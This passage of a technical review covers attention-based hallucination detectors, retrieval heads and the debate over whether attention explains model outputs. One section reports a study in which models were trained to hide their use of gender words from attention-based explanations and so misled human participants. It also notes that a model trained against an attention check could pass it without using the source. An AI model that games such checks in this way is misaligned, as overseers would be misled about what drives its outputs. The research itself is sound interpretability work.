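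Changing the task accounts for much of this weakness. Lookback Lens scored 0.871 and 0.853 on windows from held-out responses in the task it had trained on, and lost about 0.2 when it moved from questions to summaries or the reverse. The hidden-state classifier lost more, falling from about 0.96 to 0.58. Attention ratios seem to transfer better than hidden states, at least on windows, but much of what Lookback Lens learns is still specific to one kind of task.

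### Some heads point the other way

The logistic regression in Lookback Lens gives some heads positive weights, so that a higher ratio counts as evidence of grounding, and others negative weights, so that it counts as evidence of unsupported text. This differs from the simple version of the theory, which predicts that more attention to the source is better on every head.

A hypothetical detector with two heads illustrates the effect. Head A has a weight of +4, head B has a weight of −3, and the constant is zero.

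| Span | Ratio, head A | Ratio, head B | Average ratio | z | Probability grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It will reopen on 20 June" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "The repairs will cost £40,000" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | −0.2 | 0.45 |

The unsupported sentence has the higher average ratio, but the detector still ranks it as less likely to be grounded. Simply averaging the two heads would rank the sentences in the wrong order.

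Chuang and colleagues tested how much different groups of heads contribute by training new detectors on subsets of them. When they trained on questions and tested on marked spans in summaries, the 100 heads with the largest weights, whether positive or negative, reached an AUROC of 0.828, close to the 0.853 for all heads. The 100 heads with the most positive weights reached only 0.754, and the 100 with the most negative reached 0.744. The ten heads with the largest weights reached only 0.712. The middle layers did best, but no block of four layers matched the full set.

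In a regression on many related measurements, a head can get a negative weight just to correct for another head, so a negative weight does not prove that the head attends more to the source during errors. One answer does provide some direct evidence. While the model wrote the unsupported phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century", the heads with the most positive weights had lower ratios and those with the most negative weights had slightly higher ones. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the positive heads draw facts from the source, while the negative heads keep the response consistent with itself, which requires attention to generated text. They did not test this explanation. The detector learns a pattern across many heads, which "more attention to the source is better" describes poorly.

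### Using the detector on a larger model and during writing

If the pattern is general to language models, it should carry over from one model to another. The attention heads of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 have no obvious match in the smaller model, so Chuang and colleagues ran both models over the smaller model's responses and fitted a linear regression that predicts the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. They could then apply the original classifier to the converted ratios without retraining it.

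When a detector was transferred to a larger model and a different task, its AUROC on marked spans was 0.735 for summaries and 0.782 for answers, compared with 0.840 and 0.843 for a detector trained on the larger model itself. On windows, the transferred detector scored 0.588 and 0.605, and the one trained on the larger model scored 0.604 and 0.608. Some of the pattern therefore transfers between two models of the same family, but the signal on windows was weak even without transfer.

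The researchers also used the detector to choose what the model writes. The model samples eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, keeps the one the detector scores best, and repeats the process. The detector cannot rank single tokens because the model computes its attention before it picks the next token, so every candidate has the same attention pattern.

The detector used to guide decoding was trained only on CNN/DM summaries. On 1,000 XSum articles, guidance raised the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged fully supported from 49.0 to 58.6 per cent. In one case, the summary from greedy decoding included an invented sum, "$100m (£64m)", which the guided version left out. On Natural Questions, the share of correct answers rose from 71.2 to 74.2 per cent. The same procedure, which samples eight candidates, gave between 47.5 and 48.9 per cent on XSum with hidden-state classifiers,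 so sampling alone does not explain the gain.

The XSum result calls for caution for two reasons. GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and judged the summaries, so the detector may have learned GPT-4o's tendencies as well as what the source supports. The entailment model, which uses no attention weights, also did just as well when it was used to choose the continuations, at 59.0 per cent. On the larger Llama 2, the transferred detector improved the XSum result by 3.2 percentage points, but it brought no clear gain when the task changed as well as the model.

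Chuang and colleagues suggested that changing the attention weights directly might be faster than sampling several continuations. *COMPASS* (2025) does this with a feedback controller that adjusts individual attention heads as the model writes, based on how much the model is relying on its context. It reports lower hallucination rates from a single pass.

### Retrieval heads

Lookback Lens finds useful heads by fitting labels, but this does not explain what those heads do. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead started with a specific task, copying a requested fact out of a long input. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short sentence in a long unrelated text and asks the model about it. One hidden sentence recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to enjoy San Francisco in sunny weather.

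A head counts as copying a token when the model writes a token from the hidden sentence and the head gives its largest attention weight to that same token in the sentence. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies. If it copies nine of ten tokens, its score is 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with different input lengths and positions of the hidden sentence, and called any head that averaged above 0.1 a retrieval head.

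Only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads passed this low threshold, which would be roughly 30 to 60 of the 1,024 heads in the smaller Llama 2. Between 45 and 73 per cent of heads scored zero. The researchers found the same pattern in four model families. Fine-tuned models used largely the same retrieval heads as the model they came from, with correlations above 0.8 between their scores, but correlations between families were below 0.1. An average over all heads may therefore hide the signal from the few that copy, and a list of useful heads for one family does not show which heads are useful in another.

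Wu and colleagues then masked, or switched off, the 50 strongest retrieval heads, and every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. With its retrieval heads masked, a model still wrote fluently but recommended going to the beach instead of eating a sandwich in the park, the answer given in the text. Masking fewer heads often led to incomplete answers, such as one that mentioned the sandwich but not the park.

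The effect extended beyond hidden sentences. On questions that GPT-4 had written about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads in a Mistral model lowered the overlap between its answers and the reference answers by up to 23.1 per cent. Masking them made little difference when the model answered general-knowledge questions directly from what it had learned in training. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the model needs these heads to get facts from its source.

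When the unmasked models made up an answer, their retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the input. This also fits the theory, because the first token is a common attention sink, which heads attend to without gathering much information. But the models also made errors in which the retrieval heads were active and attended to the wrong passage.

Sinks can inflate the lookback ratio. The first token belongs to the prompt, so if the ratio counts the whole prompt as the source, as *LEMON* describes it, a head that attends mostly to the first token appears to attend closely to the source. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that sinks in the prompt are not consistently associated with a lower risk of hallucination, and attributes them to a collapse of attention. It closely links sinks among the generated tokens to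 hallucinated output, which agrees with the original idea. Attention to the model's own text may therefore be a clearer sign of hallucination than attention to the prompt is of grounded text.

Retrieval heads exist in newer models too. Ma and Okazaki (*From Interpretability to Performance*, 2026) studied Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. They had each model answer ordinary user requests twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked, and then trained it to prefer the intact version's responses. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1's average score on a long-context benchmark rose from 46.4 to 48.7. Its score for writing with citations rose from 3.1 to 5.3, and its score for ranking passages rose from 13.7 to 18.2. When they masked other heads instead, the average rose only to 47.2.

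The advantage appeared only in some tasks and models. For summarisation, masking other heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads (34.6 against 33.5). This makes sense if retrieval heads mainly find and copy exact words, because a grounded paraphrase such as "early May" takes more than copying. The gains were smaller in Qwen3, whose retrieval is spread over more heads. At the longest input length, masking random heads in Qwen3 worked slightly better than masking its retrieval heads.

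### Attention as an audit of clinical summaries

In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors could use attention to find which sentences of a summary to check. Their method, ClinTrace, needs no training. For each generated token, it averages the attention weights over all heads and layers, then adds up these averages within each source sentence. Suppose the three sentences of the library notice receive totals of 0.010, 0.025 and 0.005 when the model writes "June". ClinTrace links the token to the second sentence and gives it a groundedness score of 0.025. It combines the token scores into a score for each generated sentence.

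The tests used 1,662 doctor-patient conversations and 1,603 radiology reports. Claude Opus 4.6 classified each generated sentence as fully supported, partly supported or unsupported by the source. About 38 per cent of the sentences failed, counting partial support as a failure.

The results differed sharply between the two models tested. For HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model fine-tuned on medical data, the groundedness score had an AUROC of 0.767. When Yan and colleagues withheld the 20 per cent of sentences with the lowest scores, the supported share rose from 61.7 to 72.6 per cent. Withholding 60 per cent raised it to 80.4 per cent. For Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, the AUROC was 0.586, and keeping only the highest-scoring sentences could lower the supported share.

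A simple comparison method measured how similar each generated sentence was to its closest source sentence, without using the model's attention. It scored 0.764 on the medical model and 0.697 on Qwen3-8B. Attention at best matched these scores, but it needs no second model.

Yan and colleagues also chose the best-performing method of combining token scores for each model, which makes the AUROCs somewhat optimistic. Taking the mean worked for HuatuoGPT, the medical model, but gave an AUROC of 0.518 on Qwen3-8B, close to guessing. They suggest that medical training gives a model more structured attention. The comparison cannot establish this, because HuatuoGPT builds on an earlier Qwen model, so medical training is not the only difference between it and Qwen3-8B.

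ClinTrace was much better at finding the relevant part of the source. Its links closely matched the source sentences Claude had picked out, with F1 scores of 88 to 97 out of 100. But 37 per cent of the medical model's correctly linked sentences lacked full support. Yan and colleagues describe the signal as correlational and say that high attention to a passage does not prove grounding.

### Attention to audio in speech models

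A speech model transcribes or translates a recording, so its source is audio. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) adapted the lookback ratio to speech models in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*. They left the written instructions out of the source and used each head's total attention to the audio and to the generated text instead of the averages per token. A head that splits its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between the audio and the generated text then has a ratio of 0.8 however much the model has written, which removes the direct effect of length.

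They also measured how attention moves through the recording. In a correct transcription, some attention heads move through the audio in step with the words. In a hallucinated one, their attention can return to the start of the recording and stay there. Because this attention is still on the audio, measuring only the amount may miss the failure. They therefore used three measures alongside the ratio: how similar the audio attention is from one step to the next, how widely attention is spread over the audio, and how widely it is spread over the text.

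The researchers trained the detectors on 40,000 clips of parliamentary speech and evaluated them by the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare errors better than AUROC does. Random guessing would score about 0.03, because about 3 per cent of the transcriptions were labelled as hallucinated. For Voxtral-3B, the audio ratio scored 0.67 and mean output entropy scored 0.44. For Qwen-2-Audio, they scored 0.56 and 0.49.

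The advantage did not hold up well on noisy telephone calls. With Qwen-2-Audio, perplexity scored 0.69 and the audio ratio 0.60. The attention detectors flagged 67 to 79 per cent of that model's transcriptions, although only 21 per cent were labelled as hallucinated. With Voxtral-3B, the ratio and entropy scored about the same.

Detectors trained on transcription did even worse on translations, scoring 0.15 and 0.08 for the two models, where guessing would score 0.05. Detectors trained on translations scored 0.44 for both models, compared with 0.25 and 0.17 for the best methods without training. For the audio ratio, only about a fifth of the 50 most useful heads were the same for the two tasks. As with Lookback Lens, attention contained a useful signal, but the detector had to learn it again for each task.

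The transcription labels measure only indirectly whether the audio supports the output. Waldendorf and colleagues compared each output with a reference transcript and labelled it as hallucinated if the words and meaning differed enough. They set the cut-off using 1,950 examples that people had checked. At that cut-off, 98 per cent of the flagged outputs were real hallucinations, but the rule found only 44 per cent of all hallucinations. For translation, they labelled the 5 per cent of outputs with the lowest quality scores as hallucinated, so those results may reflect bad translation more than invented content.

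### Attention signals tested against correct answers

Other recent detectors use attention to predict whether an answer is right, which is a different question from whether a source supports it.

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) measure attention to the token just before the one being written. Some heads usually give that token a lot of weight, and the weight tends to drop when the model makes an error. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama 3.1 8B said a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger, and one head's attention to the preceding token fell sharply at "falcon".

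Their method, RAUQ, picks the head in each layer with the highest average attention to the preceding token. It then updates a confidence score c as the model writes:

c(now) = α × p + (1 − α) × a × c(previous)

Here p is the probability of the chosen token, a is the head's attention to the preceding token, and α is the weight on p. Suppose p is 0.5, the preceding token's confidence is 0.8 and α is 0.2. If a is 0.9, the new confidence is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.68. If a is 0.3, it is only about 0.29. RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of these scores over the answer and takes the highest result among the middle layers.

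Lookback Lens usually treats attention to generated text as a bad sign, whereas RAUQ treats attention to the latest token as a good one. Both can be right because they use different heads. Even in Lookback Lens, the negative heads attended more to generated text when that text was grounded.

RAUQ did better than most of the alternatives on question answering, summarisation and translation, and added less than 1 per cent to the running time. It needs no labels, unlike Lookback Lens, which Vazhentsev and colleagues describe as limited outside its training domain. Attention accounts for only part of RAUQ's performance. Vazhentsev and colleagues improved an older attention score by removing the prompt tokens and selecting heads as RAUQ does. This raised its average from 0.07 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking of answers by quality and 1 is a perfect one. The full method, which adds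 token probabilities and carries confidence forward, reached 0.41. For instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, they set α to 0.9, which leaves attention a small role.

The question-answering tests compared responses with reference answers, and the translation tests used a quality score. RAUQ's results are therefore mainly about correctness.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, also tested correctness but measured how concentrated a head's attention is, wherever it goes. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform attention, which equals ln T − H for T available tokens and attention entropy H. With 100 tokens, evenly spread attention scores 0, attention shared equally by 10 tokens scores 2.30, and attention on a single token scores 4.61. A logistic regression combines the averages from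 all the heads.

With three small models, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.91 on TruthfulQA, about 0.84 on the trivia set TriviaQA, and between 0.77 and 0.95 on school arithmetic. All the labels came from comparing the model's answer with the correct one, so none of these figures measures whether a supplied passage supported the answer. In one test on TriviaQA, attention within the prompt, before the model had written anything, gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for attention during the answer. Part of what the detector picks up may therefore be that a question is one the model is likely to get wrong.

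Heads also put nearly all their weight on very few tokens more often in wrong answers than in correct ones, mostly at names, so concentrated attention was not a sign that an answer was correct. ClinTrace treats concentration on one source sentence as a sign of support, but van Dijk's measure does not distinguish a source sentence from an attention sink or the model's own last word. The useful heads also changed between datasets, and the regression selected no head common to all three models.

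## The view that attention weights do not explain the output

Sceptics doubt that attention weights explain why a model wrote what it did, because the weights do not show how much the output would have changed if the attention head had divided its attention differently. For example, a head can give 80 per cent of its attention to a library notice while the model writes "20 June", but the model might have written that date even without the notice.

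The dispute began in 2019 with models much simpler than today's text generators. Most were classifiers built on a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and updates a running state. A bidirectional version processes the text in both directions, so its state at each word reflects the words on both sides. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

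### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both ideas on models that labelled film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital notes, answered questions about short texts, or judged whether one sentence followed from another.

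They compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across the tasks. For negative sentences in one film-review dataset it was 0.34, which means the two measures ordered about 67 per cent of word pairs the same way.

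The agreement was much better, between 0.50 and 0.79, when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word separately. Much of the problem therefore seems to arise because the recurrent network mixes information from different words before the attention layer.

"Attention is not Explanation" reports a search for alternative weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the model attended to "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The search found weights that favoured "was" instead and gave the same probability. Shuffling this review's weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006.

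The arithmetic of these models shows how this can happen. The final layer in effect gives each word's state a score s, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of the scores:

P(positive) = σ(a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …)

Here each a is an attention weight, and σ converts any number to a probability. Suppose the recurrent network has spread the effect of "waste" so widely that the states at "waste" and "was" both score −4.6. However the model divides its attention between them, the average is −4.6 and the probability is 0.01. A reader who saw the weight on "was" would be wrong about which word caused the result.

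For many examples in every dataset, Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction, though less often where a few words determined the prediction. For instance, when a model concluded from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably.

### What the alternative patterns prove

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence of weak agreement but not the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention from its own states, and training adjusts the attention layer and the other layers together. Jain and Wallace inserted new weights by hand, separately for each text, so no model had produced them. Even if other weights would have given the same answer, the real ones may still have contributed to it. If the library notice gave the reopening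 date twice, a model could copy it from the first mention even though the second would give the same answer. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's terms, attention can be one of several possible explanations.

They also checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word equal weight. On two news-topic tasks, F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so changing the weights could hardly have mattered much there. The diabetes task is a fairer test, because F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

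To get alternative weights that a real model would produce, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new models to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They succeeded with little or no loss of accuracy. The new attention patterns differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had set by hand, but the result still supports the sceptics' claim that attention is easy to change.

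They then gave each set of weights to a much simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights reflect which words matter for the task, they should help this network too. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores.

| Weights supplied to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
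| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were better than the ones the simple network learned on all four tasks. On film reviews, the alternative weights were worse than equal weights. Trained attention therefore contains information about which words matter, and the alternatives usually lose much of it.

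Whether this makes attention an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes what the model actually did. They conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that the alternative patterns are a concern for anyone seeking a single faithful one. Judging whether a model used its source requires a faithful explanation. A link from "20 June" to the right sentence of the notice helps someone check the date, but it doesn't establish that the model got the date from there.

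### Removing what the model attends to most

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tried a simpler change that stays closer to the model's own attention weights. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted the star ratings of reviews. The main model attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text.

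Removing the sentence with the most attention changed the predicted class in 9 to 14 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 2 to 5 per cent when a random other sentence was removed. Attention was therefore better than chance at finding influential sentences, but removing the most heavily weighted one usually left the prediction unchanged. Redundancy explains part of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to reveal the topic.

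Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time, in order of importance, until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words or sentences, cases where ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention were at least 1.6 times as common as the reverse. In models without such an encoder, attention generally did as well as gradients or better, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's findings.

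The test is harder to apply to a language model. A classifier with five classes keeps the same answer through many small changes, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so removing almost any attention weights might change its top choice from "shut" to "close". Serrano and Smith say that a version for language models would need a meaningful threshold for how much the output has to change.

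### Training a model to hide what it uses

None of these tests shows whether a model can rely heavily on a word while giving it almost no attention. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that it can. They chose a set of words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

A is the total attention on the chosen words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.07 when A is 0.503 and almost zero when A is 0.0008.

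One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. A recurrent model normally gave 50.3 per cent of its attention to words such as "she" and "Mr", and classified 96.4 per cent of the biographies correctly. When those words were removed, accuracy fell to 93.3 per cent. After training with a penalty for attending to them, the model gave them 0.08 per cent of its attention and was still 96.4 per cent accurate. In a human study, the altered attention patterns convinced participants that such models did not take gender into account.

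The contrast was sharper in a task where pronouns alone determined the right label. The recurrent model kept its perfect accuracy with almost no attention on the pronouns, although its accuracy was only 63.3 per cent without them. But when the chosen words were an entire film-review sentence, pushing attention away from them lowered accuracy from 76.9 to 60.6 per cent.

Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which the models still used penalised words while giving them little attention. Recurrent connections can move information from a penalised word to its neighbours, which the model can attend to without penalty. When the researchers blocked that route, the models tended to give the penalised words larger vectors, so that a tiny weight still had a large effect.

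"Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations" (2019) found that attention was easy to manipulate by penalising models during training for attending to chosen words. This worked in BERT, an early transformer, and in models that generate sequences, including ones that copied their input or translated English into German. The sequence tasks are the closest of the 2019 experiments to summarising from a source. Ordinary language models are trained without this penalty, so the experiments show what is possible rather than what usually happens. But they suggest that a model trained to do well on an attention-based check could learn to attend to the source more without using it more.

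### What carries over to text generators

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter both relied mainly on experiments. This ties their conclusions to the models they tested. Jain and Wallace left out tasks that generate sequences, and Wiegreffe and Pinter used only recurrent models that chose between two labels. Their correlations and percentages are weak evidence about a language model with over a thousand attention heads. The reasons for those results apply more broadly, and transformers have three features that can make attention weights differ from influence on the output.

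#### Value vectors differ in size

A position's contribution to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the position's vector after the head has transformed it.

| Position | Attention weight | Length of vector | Length of contribution |
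|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "20" in the notice | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The token in the notice gets one ninth of the first token's weight, but its contribution is more than five times as large. A detector that used only the weights would register the notice as having little effect on the head's output.

Length is still an imperfect measure of influence. Two contributions of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may not use what a head adds.

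Different sets of weights can also produce exactly the same result. If three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2, putting all the weight on the middle one gives 1, and so does splitting it equally between the outer two. Real value vectors have many more dimensions, but when a long source has more tokens than the head has dimensions, the weights can always be changed without changing the head's output. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, describes ways to correct raw attention for this problem and for differences in vector size.

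These objections apply most directly to methods that average raw weights, such as ClinTrace. The regression in Lookback Lens can learn to ignore a head whose contributions are always small, but it cannot correct for differences between the tokens that one head attends to, because its input includes only the head's average weights.

#### Sinks absorb attention

A head that finds nothing relevant often gives much of its weight to an attention sink, such as the first token of the text. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured average attention at different distances in several small language models. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a token 80 positions back received an average weight of about 0.001. At 100 positions back, the average was about 0.04, because their sampling often made that position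 the first token. They excluded this distance from their analysis.

An attention sink can make a measure of attention to the source move in the wrong direction. Suppose a head divides its attention as follows at two points in the summary.

| Attention to | Early in the summary | Later in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| The notice | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| The model's own text | 0.05 | 0.20 |

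Attention to the notice has quadrupled, but a measure that counts the whole prompt as the source would fall from 0.95 to 0.80. A measure that left out the first token and compared only the notice with the model's own text would stay at 0.67. The choice of what to count can therefore decide whether the source's influence seems to rise, fall or stay the same.

#### Later layers attend to mixtures

In the later layers of a transformer, the state at each position contains information from many earlier tokens. For example, the state at the full stop after "It will reopen on 20 June" may include the date. If the full stop's position gives "20" a weight of 0.6 in an early layer, and the position being written gives the full stop a weight of 0.5 in a later layer, then "20" has an indirect weight of about 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), even if the later head gives "20" itself no attention. Multiplying the weights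 ignores the sizes of the vectors and the feed-forward layers in between.

The model's own text can also carry information from the source. Once the model has copied "20" into its summary, an attention head can read the date from the summary without attending to the notice again. Low attention to the source shows only that the head did not read from it directly at that step. High attention to a source token is just as ambiguous, because the token's hidden state may also contain information from elsewhere in the prompt.

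### Recent tests on language models

Researchers have since tested attention in models that generate text. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes break instructions not to use a particular word. It compares failures and successes when the pressure to produce the forbidden word was high. Attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both. Nearly the same pattern of attention thus led to opposite outcomes. However, these figures are averages over all heads, so they could hide a difference in a few important ones. The paper describes attention as a routing signal, which shows where information could flow but not directly whether the model used it.

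Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested how well raw attention identifies the input tokens that affect the output. They used only last-layer attention from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each input, they randomly blanked out tokens according to their attention scores and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If attention identifies the right tokens, removing high-scoring ones should change the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping them should largely preserve it (sufficiency).

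Earlier versions of these measures favoured methods that gave high scores to many tokens. On film reviews, for example, random scores kept about 80 tokens on average, while attention kept 17. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the input, then combined the results for shares from 5 to 95 per cent.

Attention was no better than random scores overall on comprehensiveness. Across five datasets, it averaged 0.768 for one model, compared with 0.779 for random scores, and 0.507 for the other, compared with 0.499. Attention did better than random scores on sufficiency in both models, at 0.493 compared with 0.427 and 0.461 compared with 0.365.

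The comprehensiveness averages combine classification and text generation, where attention performed differently. Attention did much worse than random scores on some of the three classification datasets. On the other two datasets, which ask for either an explanation of why something happened in a story or a short biography, it beat random scores in both models and on both measures, although one of the gaps was as small as 0.633 against 0.615. Gradient methods also scored below random on some tasks, which suggests that the measure itself is noisy. Still, these results contradict the strongest form of the sceptical view, that attention in a text generator gives no information about which tokens matter.

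### Raising attention to function words

Comparing attention with importance does not show what would happen if someone changed the attention. Dangal and Shakya changed the attention to function words, in which they included articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They proposed that these tokens might gather information from nearby text and pass it on over longer distances. If so, making the model attend to them more should help it use its context.

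Relay-aware attention adds a constant δ to the score of every function word before softmax, in all heads and layers. At the strongest setting, δ = 2, this multiplies each function word's weight by about 7.4 before softmax rescales all the weights to sum to one. After rescaling, average attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16 per cent in Meta's OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139.

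The extra attention brought almost no benefit. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement. OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse by up to 5 points, though that result comes from only two runs.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention reflects what a model does without causing it, and that function words matter because of the information in their states. As support, they cite another experiment of theirs, in which adding commas at likely clause boundaries harmed predictions less than adding random content words. They acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because they put the content words in random places.

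Several limits weaken the main result as evidence. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so they don't know whether it also occurred at distances of 40 to 90, where the lack of benefit matters most. The models had at most 3.2 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, and the texts were at most 512 tokens long. The paper reports changes in "degradation", which it formally defines as the fall in attention with distance, but it doesn't explain how this measures the quality of the models' predictions.

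The experiment raised attention to function words instead of to a source passage, which is its most important limit for grounding. Extra attention to "the" and "of" does not give a model new facts in the way that extra attention to a date such as "20 June" might. The method also changed every head equally. Masking retrieval heads, a far more selective change, did stop models from finding facts in their input, so the experiment does not show that attention generally has no effect.

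Another experiment is meant to show that the fall in attention with distance does not determine how well a model retrieves facts. Each model was given four similar facts about people with invented names, and passed if it ranked the right name above the other three. Random guessing would pass 25 per cent of the time.

| Model | Fall in average attention, from 5 to 80 tokens back | Right name ranked first, 80 tokens back |
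|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84% |

Dangal and Shakya write that the comparison between Llama and OPT goes against what one would predict from attention, but their figures suggest the reverse. The model that kept the most attention at long range also retrieved the most facts, and the model that kept the least retrieved the fewest. Three models that differ in size and design cannot establish a link between attention and retrieval, but they don't rule one out. A better argument for their view is that Llama and OPT both retrieved more facts as the fact moved further away, even though attention fell. Llama's retrieval rose from 35.5 per cent at 10 tokens to 58.5 per cent at 80. However, the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance, which may have made the right one easier to pick out.

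### Predicting unsupported text without explaining it

Someone who only wants to know which sentences to check may not need an explanation. If low attention to the source usually accompanies unsupported text, it is a useful warning whatever the reason. *Order in the Court* repeats a question from earlier work about why researchers use attention when other measures of importance exist. One answer, for this purpose, is that the model already computes attention weights as it writes, while a gradient needs an additional backward pass through the network.

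A signal can predict unsupported text for a reason that later disappears. Suppose a model tends to summarise a document accurately and then add an invented remark at the end. Attention to the source may fall towards the end of a summary only because the model has more of its own text to attend to. A detector trained on these summaries would learn to associate low attention with unsupported text, and would score well on similar summaries. If the model then had to give one-sentence answers, an invented detail might come in the first few words, where attention to the source is still high. The detector would miss this detail, and its AUROC on the summaries would not have revealed the problem.

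A signal that reflects how the model produces grounded text is more likely to keep working. If an attention head supplies the date by copying it from the notice, its attention should remain informative for as long as the model gets dates that way. Researchers can test whether the head does this by changing the head or the notice and seeing whether the date changes.

A detector's accuracy on one task and model, without such support, is evidence only about that task and model. Lookback Lens did worse when the task changed, and ClinTrace worked much better on one model than on another. Anyone who changes the model, the prompt or the kind of document would have to measure the detector's accuracy again.

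## The view that grounding must be tested by removing the source

Attention and entropy are measured in a single run of the model with the source in place, so neither shows what the model would have written without it. Some researchers therefore change the source and measure how much the output changes. On this view, if a model is given a library notice and writes "20 June", the date depends on the notice only if it becomes less likely when the notice is removed.

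### Comparing two runs

The simplest test starts from a finished answer. The model reads the question and the answer twice, once with the source and once without, and each run gives a probability for every token in the answer. The log ratio compares the two:

log ratio = ln [ p(token | source, question, answer so far) / p(token | question, answer so far) ]

Suppose "20" has a probability of 0.90 with the notice and 0.02 without it. The log ratio is ln 45, or about 3.8, so the date depends heavily on the notice. In "the Mill Street branch will lend books", the token "books" might have 0.95 with the notice and 0.93 without it, because lending books is what libraries do. Its log ratio is about 0.02. Both tokens are very likely when the notice is present, so the first run alone would not reveal the difference. (The decoding method of van der Poel and colleagues uses a similar comparison to choose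 tokens.)

Leaving out the source also shortens the prompt and may leave a question about a document that isn't there. *LUMINA* instead replaces the source with random documents. It also compares the whole spread of likely next tokens and takes their meanings into account, so a switch from "close" to "shut" counts for less than a switch from "20" to "3". To check that this measures use of the source, the researchers compared answers written with and without documents. Answers written with documents scored higher on average in all four models. But each test covered more than 65,000 tokens, enough to confirm even a small average difference, so passing it is little evidence that the score is reliable for a single token.

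### Comparing internal states

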